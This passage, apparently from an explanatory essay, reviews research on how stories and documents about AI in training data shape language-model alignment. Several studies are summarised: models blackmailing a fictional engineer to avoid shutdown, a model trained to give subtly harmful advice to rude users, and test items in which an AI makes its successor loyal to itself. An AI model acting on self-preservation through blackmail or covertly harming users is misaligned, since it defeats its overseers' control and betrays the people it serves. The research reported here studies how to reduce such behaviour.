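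Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with one aligned and one misaligned choice. Claude wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers or to the AI itself. The added documents covered situations from the first group of questions below but not from the second.

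| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents did not cover. The documents about badly behaved AIs made little difference. A model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the 45 per cent rate for ordinary text may partly reflect random answers from a small model. Even so, removing discussion of AI clearly changed the answers.

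The well-behaved model kept its advantage after further training as an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, it made the misaligned choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one after the assistant training. Early bad examples may make bad behaviour easier to correct later, but Tice and colleagues do not know whether this explains the result.

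This experiment did not isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and safety research along with stories, and the added documents included research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction. Tice and colleagues also tried stories alone, using one set of 5,219 rewritten public-domain works, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and another of 28,872 stories about a virtuous being. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. Stories devote many words to scenery and other characters, and a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a river journey to a question about being shut down.

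### Teaching a model with better stories

In 2025 Anthropic reported that several companies' models, including its own Claude Opus 4, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, suggests that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name, which fits this explanation.

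Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on new AI-written stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. The stories described the characters' reasoning and feelings as well as their actions. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to other documents about good behaviour reduced misbehaviour in the tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution and many positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

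Fiction was a less efficient remedy than a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude gave people thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. Those conversations reduced misbehaviour in a group of similar tests almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories mattered. Their models were more capable than Tice's, and their stories explained the characters' decisions, but nobody has tested whether either difference accounts for the better results.

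The press focused instead on what caused the blackmail. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks it came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a model without science fiction. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but this does not prove that bad stories caused it.

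### Which characters models copy

Stories can affect a model even if they contain no machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of them, someone insults the adviser, who responds with advice that sounds helpful but is subtly harmful. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user was rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on stories with good advisers gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users.

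The test conversations covered situations that did not appear in the stories, so the model had to work out the pattern. In another experiment, the characters' body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets, though they never said so and still gave good advice about them. After training, Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task when offered an alternative.

Models copied some characters more than others. The researchers mixed stories about helpful people, who started talking about bees when told not to do something, with stories about dismissive people, who talked about crows. The model more often copied the helpful characters' habit of talking about bees. When instructed to be dismissive, it copied more from the dismissive characters.

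If this pattern holds for fictional machines, HAL might be a worse influence than Ellison's AM, because HAL is polite and useful for most of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which makes it more like a chatbot. Nobody has tested this. The 100 harmful stories totalled about the length of one novel, but they all repeated the same behaviour and made up a noticeable share of a small training set. A single novel in a training set of trillions of words would probably have much less effect.

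In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used fiction to test models rather than to train them. They used a language model to recall important decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and turn them into 9,056 questions. For a sample of 51 questions, people then judged which answers were acceptable. The fictional machines' decisions matched people's judgement 21.2 per cent of the time, while a current model's choices matched it 79.4 per cent.

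So a model can learn these stories well and still choose differently from the machines in them, at least after its developers have trained it to behave well. The comparison is weak evidence of how often real machines would go wrong. The questions also rely on the model's memory of each work, which was sometimes wrong. In *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat to itself, but in the question its goal is to preserve life on the planet.

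Sermanet and colleagues also had a model write rules that would have prevented the fictional machines' bad decisions. Adding a set of these rules to the model's instructions raised its agreement with people to 95.8 per cent. When the instructions were designed to make the model misbehave, adding the rules raised agreement from 23.3 to 92.3 per cent. Some rules kept conflicts from the stories they were based on. One, from Čapek's play about a robot rebellion, forbids a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense".
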